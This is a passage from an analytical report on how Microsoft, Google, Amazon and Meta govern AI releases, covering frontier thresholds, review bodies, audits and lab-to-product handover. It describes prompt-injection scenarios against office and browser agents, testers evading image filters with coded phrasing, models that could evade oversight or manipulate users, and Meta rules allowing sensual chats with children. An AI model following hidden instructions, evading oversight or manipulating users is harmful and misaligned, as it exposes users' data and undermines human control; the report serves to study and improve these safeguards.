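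Google has set two tracked levels so far. The first covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The second covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out the details of its own deployment. A model reaches this second level if Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. Microsoft has so far listed the danger of undermining human control without setting a threshold for it.

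Tracked levels solve only part of the problem, because Google has none for cyberattacks or manipulation. The phishing model in the earlier example would reach Google's critical level only if the expected harm were severe. Otherwise, only company-wide policies would cover it, much as at Microsoft.

The boundary between the tiers is also unclear. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe. But it notes that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google doesn't explain how they differ in practice. An outsider can't tell, for instance, whether a chemical attack that killed 20 people would count as significant or severe. The reviewer also finds the stealth level vague, because it isn't clear which tests would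 show that a model had reached it.

The two words don't help with comparisons between companies either. Amazon uses both to describe the harm behind the same set of thresholds.

### Manipulation and emotional dependence

Google treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse, in which someone uses a model to hurt others. A model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

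Research on how to measure manipulation is at an early stage. In a study described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to use no AI, talk to a model that was explicitly steered, or talk to a model without explicit steering. The researchers then measured changes in attitude and behaviour. They wanted to know both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it. The second question matters because a model might manipulate people without being told to.

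Emotional dependence is a different kind of harm. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot for six hours a day and stop seeing his friends. Nobody is using the chatbot against him, and the harm to one person is far below the scale Google has in mind. Even a model that isn't especially persuasive could have this effect if it was always available and remembered everything he told it.

Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy is a better fit for his situation. It is one of the scenario requirements in the rebuilt Responsible AI Standard, and it applies to systems that combine open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions. Teams must use techniques that prevent the system from acting like a person, and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get stronger protection. Microsoft describes several measures for its consumer products:

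- instructions that shape how the model responds;
- filters for harmful content;
- planned responses to talk of self-harm or suicide;
- age limits and parental controls.

This policy doesn't require proof that a model has an unusual ability, so it can apply to a modest model in a risky product. Its weakness is measurement. Microsoft is working with MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, on shared ways to assess psychosocial risks. Microsoft's account of the policy doesn't give a level of dependence at which a team must withhold a product.

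These rules would only partly cover a chatbot that slowly changed the political opinions of millions of users who were attached to it. Microsoft's policy would address the attachment, and the persuasion would come under the part of its frontier framework that has no levels. Google's critical level would apply only if the change in opinions was likely to cause severe harm.

### Agents with tools and permissions

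An agent's danger can depend more on what it is allowed to do than on how capable its model is. Suppose an AI office assistant can read a user's email but can't send any. An attacker sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to forward the company's payroll file. If the assistant follows the instruction, it may write a strange summary, but it can't send the file. With permission to send email, an assistant with the same model and the same cyber rating could give the attacker everyone's salary and bank details.

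Microsoft acknowledges that risk increasingly depends on how models, tools and permissions fit together, and that governance based on testing individual models is less effective at dealing with this. Under its frontier framework, Microsoft connects a model to tools to find out what the model can do, not to check whether a particular customer's assistant has too much access.

Microsoft therefore handles most of this risk through its company-wide rules. One example is Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a user's Microsoft 365 account. It qualified for a Sensitive Uses review because it can take actions. The key risks the reviewers identified included hidden instructions in outside content, attempts to bypass the safeguards, harmful content and inaccurate work. Cowork has to get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original request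 already gave permission. It also can't open anything the user can't.

These limits make sense, but they depend on the customer's setup. An employee who can open every file in the company gives Cowork the same access, and a broad first request may mean it has to ask less often.

Such risks can have little to do with a model's abilities, as a fault in Copilot shows. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, which customers use to check who has opened each file. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. Even a perfect test of the model for dangerous abilities would have missed the fault, because it was in the logging around Copilot.

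Google's frontier framework partly covers agents. Its testers try to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model, and its safeguards against misaligned models can include limits on what those models may access. But these steps are meant to address the severe and significant risks that the framework lists. The payroll leak would be serious for the company concerned but too small to count as one of those risks.

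### Moderate harms on a large scale

Frontier frameworks are also poorly suited to harms that are individually small but happen very often. Microsoft says people ask more than 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products, including Bing and Copilot. If an AI system answered all of them, and one answer in 100,000 led someone to delay treatment they needed, that would affect 500 people a day, or more than 180,000 a year.

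No threshold in the three frontier frameworks describes this harm. It would come from the model's ordinary mistakes, which don't require a dangerous ability. It would also build up gradually, whereas the Frontier Model Forum argues for a separate framework partly because some harms are too sudden or permanent to correct.

The company-wide rules can reduce the error rate. More than 250 clinicians took part in evaluations of Copilot Health, Microsoft's dedicated health service, and the developers designed it to ask follow-up questions when a user leaves out important details. Microsoft first offered it only to selected adults in the United States.

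It is harder for a product review to judge the total harm across products. Two teams can each reasonably conclude that one error in 100,000 is very good for their own product. Microsoft's central catalogue of risks and its incident records could help the company add up these harms, but its frontier framework has no rule that would lead to a pause if the total were large enough.

### Meta's chatbot rules

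Meta is the clearest example of company-wide rules failing. Like the other companies, it has both sets of rules. METR counts it among the twelve companies with a frontier framework, and it also had an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products.

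Reuters reviewed Meta's chatbot rules in August 2025, and Global News reported the findings in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

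According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were mistakes that contradicted Meta's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the updated document.

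If Stone's account is right, Meta had one policy that prohibited sexualised role play with minors and a more detailed document that allowed something close to it. People used the detailed document to build the chatbots. Approval from several departments didn't prevent the contradiction, and may have made the document look more reliable than it was.

Tests under a frontier framework would not have found the problem, because they measure advanced abilities and a chatbot can flirt with a child without them. Meta's written rules had also explicitly allowed the behaviour, so a model that followed them perfectly would still have caused harm.

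Meta has since changed its products several times:

- **After the Reuters report:** Meta updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, as The Decoder reported.
- **October 2025:** Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced controls that would let parents block AI characters and see the topics their children discussed. Mosseri runs Instagram and Wang is Meta's chief AI officer. They also said that answers to teenagers would follow guidelines inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and up.
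- **January 2026:** Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until a new version was ready. This included users it suspected of lying about their age. Teenagers could still use the general Meta AI assistant. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta had put children at risk of sexual exploitation.
- **April 2026:** After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the film industry body, Meta clarified that the association had not rated or approved any of its content settings.
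- **July 2026:** Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide risk* (2026).
- **October 2026:** Meta brought parental oversight to the Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics of their children's chats but not the conversations, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reported.

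The suspension was the strongest of these steps because it took the product away from the people at risk. It resembles the pause in a frontier framework, but no published threshold required it. The parental controls shift some of the work to families and help only if parents use them.

### The case for a narrow frontier framework

Microsoft gives good reasons for leaving some serious harms out of its frontier framework. Many harms depend on where and how people use a model, and on laws and norms that differ between countries. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a nerve agent before anyone builds a product with it, but can't fully test whether the model will treat job applicants fairly without knowing the employer, the applicants and the task. Microsoft's framework therefore treats bias as a residual risk to document, so that whoever builds a product with the model can test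 for bias in that product.

A narrow framework also keeps its strongest promise, to stop developing a model, credible. A company can make that promise about models that help with biological weapons because it expects such cases to be rare. If the promise also covered every biased or inaccurate answer, the company would have to stop constantly or interpret the promise so loosely that it meant little. A short list of harms also lets a small group of specialists concentrate on dangers that few other people in the company know how to assess.

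However, the fact that emotional dependence is hard to measure isn't a sufficient reason to leave it out of a frontier framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that the fuller frameworks from companies including Google DeepMind and Meta sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Microsoft put manipulation and loss of control on its list before it knew how to test for them, which shows that a company can include a risk while the science is unfinished.

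A narrow frontier framework also works only if the company-wide rules deal properly with the harms it leaves out, and Meta's rules didn't. The better remedy is probably to keep the framework's list of harms short and add some of its features to the company-wide rules: a described level of harm, a test for that level and a consequence for reaching it.

To test for emotional dependence, a company could give a new companion chatbot to volunteers for two months and compare them with a similar group who didn't use it. If the chatbot's users withdrew from friends and family by more than a margin set in advance, the company would have to redesign it before release. People would argue about the margin, as they already have to about the meaning of "meaningful" and "severe".

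## Who reviews a release and who can stop it

At Microsoft, Google and Amazon, specialists test a frontier model and more senior people decide whether to release it. The companies differ in how clearly they identify the people who decide, and in how separate those people are from the team that wants to launch the model.

Suppose Microsoft, Amazon and Google each train a general-purpose model that can find unknown software flaws and help a moderately skilled person use them to shut down a hospital network. Microsoft would rate the model high for cyberattacks, and the model would cross Amazon's threshold. It would also reach Google's critical level if Google judged the expected harm severe, which Google might well do because hospitals are involved.

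### Microsoft's executive decision

Under its frontier framework, Microsoft would handle the model in five steps:

1. Testers carry out the deeper capability assessment. They record their assumptions, methods and results, along with any doubts about whether the tests were good enough. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to involve outside evaluators.
2. Microsoft rates the model high, adds safeguards and tests it again.
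3. The Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive both sets of results and a recommendation on release.
4. The officers check that the recommendation rests on a good-faith attempt to find the model's full abilities and reduce its risks. They then make the final decision.
5. Microsoft publishes the model's risk classification and information about its abilities and limits, leaving out dangerous or commercially sensitive details.

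The recommendation has to make a three-part case:

- The safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium.
- The model's marginal benefits outweigh any residual risk.
- The safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

The requirement to reach a low or medium rating is the firmest, because a second round of tests can show that a model has failed it. If the hospital model still rates high, the officers have no basis for approving it, and Microsoft has promised to pause if better safeguards aren't available.

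Weighing benefits against risks leaves much more room for judgment, and Microsoft doesn't say whose benefits count. A model that mainly fills a gap in Microsoft's product range lacks the obvious public benefit of one that helps hospitals find and repair their own flaws, but the officers could approve either under the same wording.

The good-faith check is a useful addition because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. But the officers will rarely be able to judge a cyber evaluation themselves, so they depend on the testers to write down their doubts plainly.

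Microsoft doesn't name the Executive Officers in the framework or say who writes the recommendation. It also doesn't limit who can be a delegate, so the framework's wording would let the officers delegate the decision to a leader in the unit that built the model.

Only models that reach the deeper assessment have this file. MAI-Thinking-1 was probably outside the framework. If so, these rules didn't require the Executive Officers to approve its release.

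### Microsoft's company-wide reviews

Microsoft says its teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for company-wide review from July 2025 to June 2026, or about ten every working day. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and an automated system selects the requirements that apply. This makes the volume manageable and helps people who aren't AI specialists. A wrong answer can lead to a lighter review than the product needs, so Microsoft has added quality controls to catch such mistakes.

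The Office of Responsible AI runs a closer check, the Sensitive Uses review, on products whose foreseeable use or misuse could have any of three effects:

- a serious effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets healthcare first;
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with a safety alarm in a factory;
- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras that could discourage people from gathering in public.

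Microsoft handled more than 450 of these cases in the same twelve months, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30 percent involved agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30 percent involved custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

For Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's office agent, the Sensitive Uses team and the central AI Red Team identified the main risks. The product team then designed its own tests for those risks and added safeguards. Microsoft opened Cowork to users of an early-access programme in late March 2026 and released it generally in June, so the team had about three months to find problems while fewer people were exposed to them.

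It is less clear whether the Sensitive Uses reviewers could have stopped Cowork. Microsoft says they provide oversight and guidance, but doesn't say whether a product team can go ahead against their advice. Microsoft has a firmer rule for when its teams deploy another company's AI application. If the deployment is classed as a restricted use, it can't proceed.

Microsoft reports how many cases teams submitted for review but not how many releases the reviewers refused, so readers can't tell from its figures whether the reviewers refused any.

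Reviews can be effective even if few releases are refused, because teams may drop a bad idea once they know a reviewer will see it, or change a product until it is acceptable. Microsoft could show whether this happens, without naming products, by publishing how many releases were approved without changes, approved with conditions, withdrawn by the team, and refused.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the company's Responsible AI Council. The council includes corporate vice presidents from all parts of the business and meets senior leaders every quarter. Below it, division leaders put policy into practice, and "champions" in the product groups help with daily decisions. The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee hears regularly from the people who run the responsible AI programme.

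The council meets four times a year, so it can't examine ten releases a day. It is useful for setting priorities and resolving problems that reviewers can't. Scott's position gives the council technical knowledge and authority over engineers, but it also gives him, as one of the council's two leaders, a direct interest in AI products reaching customers.

Microsoft employees who think a review went wrong can report it anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Such reports matter most when a team skips a review, because the reviewers may not otherwise know about the release.

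### Two releases that missed a review

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Deployment Safety Board to review powerful OpenAI models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India, then confirmed that it had done so without the board's prior approval. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, adds that nobody had told OpenAI's directors and that one of them heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting.

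The safety board had the right to approve a release, but Microsoft controlled Bing and could start the test without the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board also did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the test. A product team may honestly think that a trial in one country isn't a release, so a review body needs to decide in advance whether such trials count. It also needs some practical control over access to the model.

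Because GPT-4 was OpenAI's model, Microsoft's current frontier framework would probably not cover a repeat of the India test, and the company-wide reviews would have to catch it.

In the second case, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of language models with downloadable weights, in April 2024 and withdrew it within about a day. They explained on X that they had accidentally missed toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or hateful output, because they hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process well. 404 Media reported that people had downloaded the models and posted copies elsewhere before the withdrawal.

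The researchers were able to publish WizardLM-2's weights without completing a required toxicity test, though the missing test isn't evidence that the model was unusually toxic. The best remedy is a technical lock on the account that publishes Microsoft's models, which would block each upload until a reviewer has recorded the test result. Microsoft has since built tools that direct teams to the right requirements and track their progress, but it doesn't say whether those tools block a release when a test is missing.

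Requiring Bing's engineers to enter a code from the safety board before connecting GPT-4 to real users would also have helped in India, as long as senior managers couldn't override this lock without leaving a record.

### Google's forums and councils

If Google had built the hospital model, it would add safeguards and write a safety case. Before an external release, the "appropriate governance function" would have to accept the residual risk. Google uses that phrase throughout its frontier framework without saying which body it means.

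Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases. This is more specific than the "leadership reviews" of models and applications mentioned in Google (2025). The forum is probably the governance function in the framework, but Google doesn't explicitly connect the two. It also doesn't say who sits on the forum or whether one member can block a release.

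Several other bodies have a part in the process:

| Body | What it does | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Reviews new models at Google DeepMind | Approves model releases |
| Application forums and central risk reviewers | Review products built with the models | Review before launch, but Google doesn't say who has the final word |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Compares Google DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations with the AI Principles | Advises |
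| AGI Safety Council | Studies extreme risks from future AI systems | Recommends safety measures |
| AGI Futures Council | Considers the long-term benefits and risks of artificial general intelligence | Makes recommendations to management and Alphabet's board |

The Responsibility and Safety Council applies Google's company-wide principles at Google DeepMind. The lab's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the council as a longstanding internal review group. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chaired it before Google reorganised the lab in August 2026.

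This council can raise problems unrelated to a capability level. For example, it might object to a partnership to build a tool for tracking protesters, even if the model involved were ordinary. But its stated role is to evaluate the work and advise the teams. The AGI Safety Council, led by Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, also makes recommendations (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The AGI Futures Council's members are more senior and include some of Alphabet's directors. It covers broad subjects, such as technical safety priorities and international standards. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the council would see the hospital model's safety case or vote on the model's release.

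Google's framework itself adds little. Its governance section is one paragraph, where Google says it has escalation procedures, clearly defined responsibilities at all levels, and legal, compliance and safety reviews. A review by a GovAI team member, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls for more substance because Google doesn't explain who makes which decision, how escalation works, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree.

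Suppose a cyber specialist finds a way around the hospital model's safeguards two days before launch, and the product lead thinks the method is too difficult to matter. The specialist can presumably escalate the disagreement. Google doesn't say to whom or, more importantly with so little time left, whether the launch has to wait for an answer.

The governance function also decides whether a trial is small and safe enough to qualify for the low-risk exception. This at least makes someone responsible for the decision, which addresses a weakness in the India case. After release, material changes to the safety case go back to the same function. Google says this may lead to a revised risk assessment or safety case, but it doesn't describe a procedure for withdrawing the model.

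### Google's changing chain of command

If the Launch Review forum is the governance function, Google DeepMind both builds the Gemini models and approves their release. The reviewers can talk to the people who trained the model, and they are more likely to notice when a reassuring result comes from a poor test. However, they may share managers, deadlines and friends with the team that wants to launch.

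Google has moved its responsibility staff in opposite directions within just over two years. In April 2024 it transferred the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety organisation.

*Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, August 2026) reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs in early September. Global affairs is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. People inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

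The worry about the team's move to global affairs is reasonable, because global affairs has its own interest in how Google's models look to governments. A finding that a model can attack hospitals is awkward for people trying to persuade legislators that Google has the risk under control. Leaving the lab could also have made the team more independent, since a reviewer who no longer works for the head of the lab can disagree with the lab more easily.

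A team outside DeepMind could also have weaker evidence to work with. Without guaranteed access to unreleased models, computing power and test results, it will learn about problems only when the lab chooses to mention them. A better arrangement would guarantee that access and have the team report to a senior risk officer who is not responsible for launches or lobbying.

Google DeepMind's leadership changed at about the same time. Demis Hassabis stepped aside as its head and became its chair, with fewer management duties, and his deputy Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the changes on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* links the reorganisation to Google's efforts to have the best models and make money from them.

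The Launch Review forum sits within a unit whose new head has been given a competitive task, and Google's public rules offer little protection to a reviewer who wants to delay an important model. None of this shows that the forum has become less careful.

### Amazon's report to the head of the model team

Amazon identifies the people who receive bad news more precisely than Google does. If the hospital model crossed its cyber threshold, Amazon would follow these steps:

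1. The evaluation team reports the result to the senior vice president (SVP) in charge of the model's development team, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel.
2. Senior leaders review the plan for safeguards and how Amazon will measure whether they work. They must approve the safeguards before deployment.
3. Amazon applies the safeguards and tests them in a separate evaluation.
4. Senior leaders review that evaluation and make the go or no-go decision.

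Models that stay below every threshold don't trigger this report. Amazon reviews their results during its ordinary launch processes, and the framework doesn't say who runs those.

It makes sense to tell the SVP the result, because the SVP controls the engineers and money needed to fix the model and can delay the launch immediately. A rule withholding it would slow the repair. Sending the report to the security chief and a lawyer as well makes it harder for the SVP to suppress it.

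Even so, the SVP has a conflict of interest, because Amazon probably judges the head of a model team partly by whether the team delivers competitive models on time. If the evaluators also work for the SVP, they have to tell their own boss when they find that the team's model is dangerous. Amazon doesn't say who the evaluators report to.

The other two recipients, the security chief and legal counsel, are only a partial counterweight, and neither has an explicit veto. A security chief should understand the hospital model very well but may know much less about a model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus. Legal counsel can warn about liability and new laws, but a legal release can still be a bad idea.

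Amazon also doesn't define "senior leadership". If the term includes the SVP, the person whose team built the model may vote on its release. The arrangement is much stronger if the term excludes the SVP, because someone outside the team then has to agree to the release.

Pressure from the model team would be most effective, and hardest for anyone else to see, before the report, when the evaluators judge whether the model has crossed the threshold. If four tests suggest it has and five suggest it hasn't, the evaluators could conclude that it falls just short, and the framework wouldn't require them to tell any of the three officers.

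Four changes would fix most of this without slowing down ordinary releases:

- The evaluators report to someone other than the SVP.
- They send borderline results to the same three people.
- The SVP can comment on the release but has no vote.
- Any evaluator who disagrees with the conclusion can attach a written note to the file.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the best-known version.

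The first line consists of the people who run a business activity and are responsible for its risks. For AI, these are the teams that build models and products. The second line sets rules, gives expert advice and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board, so that managers can't easily suppress its findings.

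The table shows where each company's review bodies fit. The companies don't present their structures this way, and some bodies could go in more than one row.

| Role | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line: builds and owns the risk | Model and product teams | Google DeepMind's model teams and Google's product teams | Model development team under its SVP |
| Second line: advises and challenges | Office of Responsible AI, Sensitive Uses reviewers and AI Red Team | Launch Review forum, central risk reviewers and Responsibility and Safety Council | Evaluation team, Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and Responsible AI Governance Program |
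| Third line: independent audit | Internal audit | Not named in the framework's governance section | Not named in the framework's governance section |
| Final decision on a frontier model | Executive Officers or their delegates | Probably the Launch Review forum | Senior leadership |
| Board's role | Oversight, with regular contact through a committee | Some directors sit on an advisory council | Not described in the framework's governance section |

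Microsoft has the most complete structure on paper. Its frontier framework is explicitly subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, and its central Office of Responsible AI is separate from the product groups. The main weakness is the limited power of this second line. The office has experts, tools and a large workload, but Microsoft doesn't publicly give its Sensitive Uses reviewers a veto.

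At Google, the second line is harder to separate from the first. The Launch Review forum has the authority to approve a model, but it belongs to the lab that made the model. Central reviewers examine applications, so Google appears to have more independent checks on what its product teams do with Gemini than on Gemini's release. Google may well audit its frontier framework too, but it hasn't said whether the auditors are independent or who they report failures to.

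If Amazon's evaluators belong to a separate risk or security organisation, the company has a recognisable second line with direct access to senior leaders. If they belong to the model team, they are part of the first line, leaving the security chief and lawyer to challenge evidence they didn't produce. Amazon says its company-wide governance programme will make adherence to the framework visible across the company, which could help an auditor but doesn't replace one.

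Outside evaluators help all three lines without belonging to any of them. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from specialist firms, including Apollo Research. In one year, Microsoft worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on subjects such as biological and cyber weapons. These testers can find things that employees miss, but the company usually chooses what they see and when, and it can release the model even if they object.

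Many banks used the three-lines model before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the model had created a misplaced sense of security. Extra reviewers can make each person less careful, because everyone assumes someone else has checked.

Internal auditors also aren't likely to know whether a cyber evaluation was hard enough, but they can do useful work that requires no expertise in AI. An auditor could pick 50 of Microsoft's 2,500 cases at random, look for the required test results, compare the approval date with the launch date and ask the reviewers whether anyone had overruled them. Both the India test and the WizardLM-2 release would have failed that check.

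## What happens when a model passes from the lab to a product

Release reviewers approve a model as the lab tested it. A product team then connects it to search, gives it a memory, lets it read customers' files and offers it to millions of people. The frontier framework still applies to the model, but most of the new risks come from the product and fall under the company-wide rules. The handover is safe only if the product team knows what the lab tested and someone tests again when the model or product changes.

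### What the lab passes on

Microsoft documents the abilities and limits, prohibited uses, test results and safeguards of each model that goes through its frontier framework. The documentation can also list tasks that the model reliably fails but would need to do to receive a high or critical rating. Microsoft also suggests further tests for whoever builds the finished system.

Products have their own documents. Since January 2026, Microsoft has published 20 cards for applications and platform services. The cards explain what Microsoft has done about safety and what it leaves to the customer.

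These documents describe a model under certain conditions, and a product can change any of them.

| What the lab assumed | What can change later |
|---|---|
| The model has the tools that the testers gave it | A product team connects a more powerful one |
| The model can't do one step of a dangerous task | A new version can, or a tool does that step |
| Filters check every request and answer | Another product uses weaker filters |
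| A small group of customers has access | The company opens the product to everyone |
| Users can't retrain the model | The company starts to offer fine-tuning |
| Rival models are as capable and less protected | The rivals add safeguards, so this model now adds more risk |

A list of tasks a model failed is especially likely to go out of date. A lab might give a model a medium rating partly because the model can't work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. If a product team then connects the model to a specialised tool that can, that reason no longer holds, and the rating may be wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

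Microsoft's six-monthly screening should catch some of these changes, because it accounts for new tools as well as further training. But a tool added the week after a screening could be in use for almost six months before the next one.

### MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2

Microsoft has described the whole path from lab to product for two of its image generators, MAI-Image-1 (released in autumn 2025) and MAI-Image-2 (spring 2026). Its account of their testing doesn't mention the frontier framework, whose list of dangerous abilities has little to do with images. The company-wide rules therefore covered the work both in the lab and in the products.

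The developers began with the training data. They filtered out material such as explicit violence and sexual images of children, so that the models would be less likely to learn to produce it. They then tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

1. They ran the model without any outside safeguards. It produced some harmful images, especially when testers used coded messages or odd phrasing to get around its training.
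2. They switched on filters for requests and finished images, along with a tool that rewrites requests before the model sees them.
3. They tried a set of hostile requests that Microsoft had collected. The images that still got through were mostly mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.
4. They repeated the exercise on a public benchmarking platform. The new detectors blocked more images, and the remaining cases were again ambiguous.
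5. They looked separately at child safety. The model sometimes drew children when nobody had mentioned them, for instance when asked for people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures too.

The first step matters most for the handover because it shows that the model wasn't safe by itself. Microsoft's favourable results apply to the model with its filters, so a product team has to receive both.

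MAI-Image-2 started with the same filters. Reviewers also manually checked more than 2,000 of its images and found very few that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying over a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low. But even finding no harmful images in a random sample of 2,000 would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one image in 670 was harmful, so a service that made a million images could still produce as many as 1,500 harmful ones. Automated tests can cover far more images, and Microsoft built a platform for them after the first model's launch.

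Microsoft added more safeguards for each product. Before offering MAI-Image-2 on Foundry, the team ran central tests for common image risks and tightened the filters for pictures of children. For consumer products such as Bing Image Creator, Microsoft adds instructions that tell the model to be cautious in doubtful cases, and automated "image judges" that check each finished picture. After release, it reviews flagged requests and images and adjusts the safeguards, so a problem found on Foundry can lead to a change in Bing.

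A Foundry customer who builds a picture app gets the platform's filters but not all of Bing's safeguards. If the app is for schoolchildren, the customer has to write cautious instructions and decide how to handle borderline images. Microsoft's low rating is a good starting point for that work, but it doesn't cover the customer's app, which Microsoft has never seen.

### Why Copilot Cowork needed another kind of review

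Copilot Cowork, an office agent, went to a Sensitive Uses review because of the actions it can take in a user's account. A review of the model alone would have missed those actions.

The product team ran its own tests of whether Cowork would resist hidden instructions, keep to its task and base its work on relevant content. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but gives no figures and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with. The result is hard to use without figures, because an agent that follows one hidden instruction in 1,000 might be acceptable for arranging meetings but much too risky for paying invoices.

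Several of Cowork's safeguards make sense only in an office. Cowork refuses to judge an individual employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. It warns the user when an outside document may contain hidden instructions, and it labels its work so recipients know AI helped produce it. A lab could train a model to do some of this, but the lab would have to guess which workplace rules mattered.

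### When Google tests a changed model again

After first assessing a model in full, Google repeats the assessment for a later version only if an improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk.

Google runs a lighter check on various versions of a model after each further round of training. It compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may not be the version just before it. This is sensible because small gains can add up. If five updates each add three points to a model's score on a hacking test, the fifth version is 15 points above the last one Google fully tested. Google can then run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities to confirm that the model is still below its thresholds.

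The check is triggered by a change to the model, so it may miss a change to the product. For example, the Chrome team could let an existing version of Gemini control a web browser without any new training. Google reduces this problem by testing models with tools that people are likely to add and by learning from incidents after release. It would be safer to require product teams to report any major new tool or permission to the people who wrote the original assessment.

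### Why internal use has lighter safeguards

Google requires misuse safeguards only for external releases because it considers its existing controls on insiders, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient. It knows who its employees are, can see what they do on company systems and can dismiss them, but it has much less control over an anonymous customer. Google still has to protect the model's weights from theft.

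That reasoning is persuasive for a few hundred researchers but weaker for an entire workforce, where someone will eventually lose a password. Agents also make it harder to separate insiders from outsiders. An employee who has passed every background check might ask an internal agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains an attacker's hidden instructions, which would let an outsider partly direct the model.

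Google's stricter rule for high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems, applies when the danger could come from the model itself. Background checks on employees don't protect against a model that undermines control.

Timing is another weakness. Google's firm deadline for a full assessment is the first external release, by which time employees could have been using the model for months. Google says it assesses risk throughout development, but a deadline tied to the first wide internal use would guarantee an assessment by that point.

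### Gemini 3 in Chrome and Search

A product team can learn little about everyday risks from a frontier assessment, as Gemini 3 shows. When Google launched the model, it published a report that compared Gemini 3 with the critical capability levels and explained why the company had judged it safe to release. Google also says that Gemini 3 resists hidden instructions better and flatters users less than earlier models.

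Google then gave Gemini the ability to carry out tasks with several steps in Chrome. Take a user who asks it to book a train, and a travel page on which an attacker has hidden an order to send the user's card details elsewhere. Google has several defences:

- A classifier checks each page for hidden instructions.
- A separate AI model reviews each action that Gemini proposes and can veto any that don't fit the user's request.
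- Limits on data access keep the agent to information related to the task.
- Chrome asks the user to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords.

Google also tests the agent with automated attacks, starting from examples written by security researchers. These defences apply whether or not Gemini reaches a critical level.

In Search, the new risk comes from personal data. A feature called Personal Intelligence lets users connect other sources of their data to Search's AI Mode or the Gemini app. Google makes this optional and lets people hold conversations without personalisation. These are decisions for a product team, because the lab can't know which emails or photos a user will later connect.

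Google's progress report doesn't give success rates for the Chrome defences. Google has publicly explained why it accepted the model's severe risks, but for the risks users are much more likely to meet, it has only listed its measures.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

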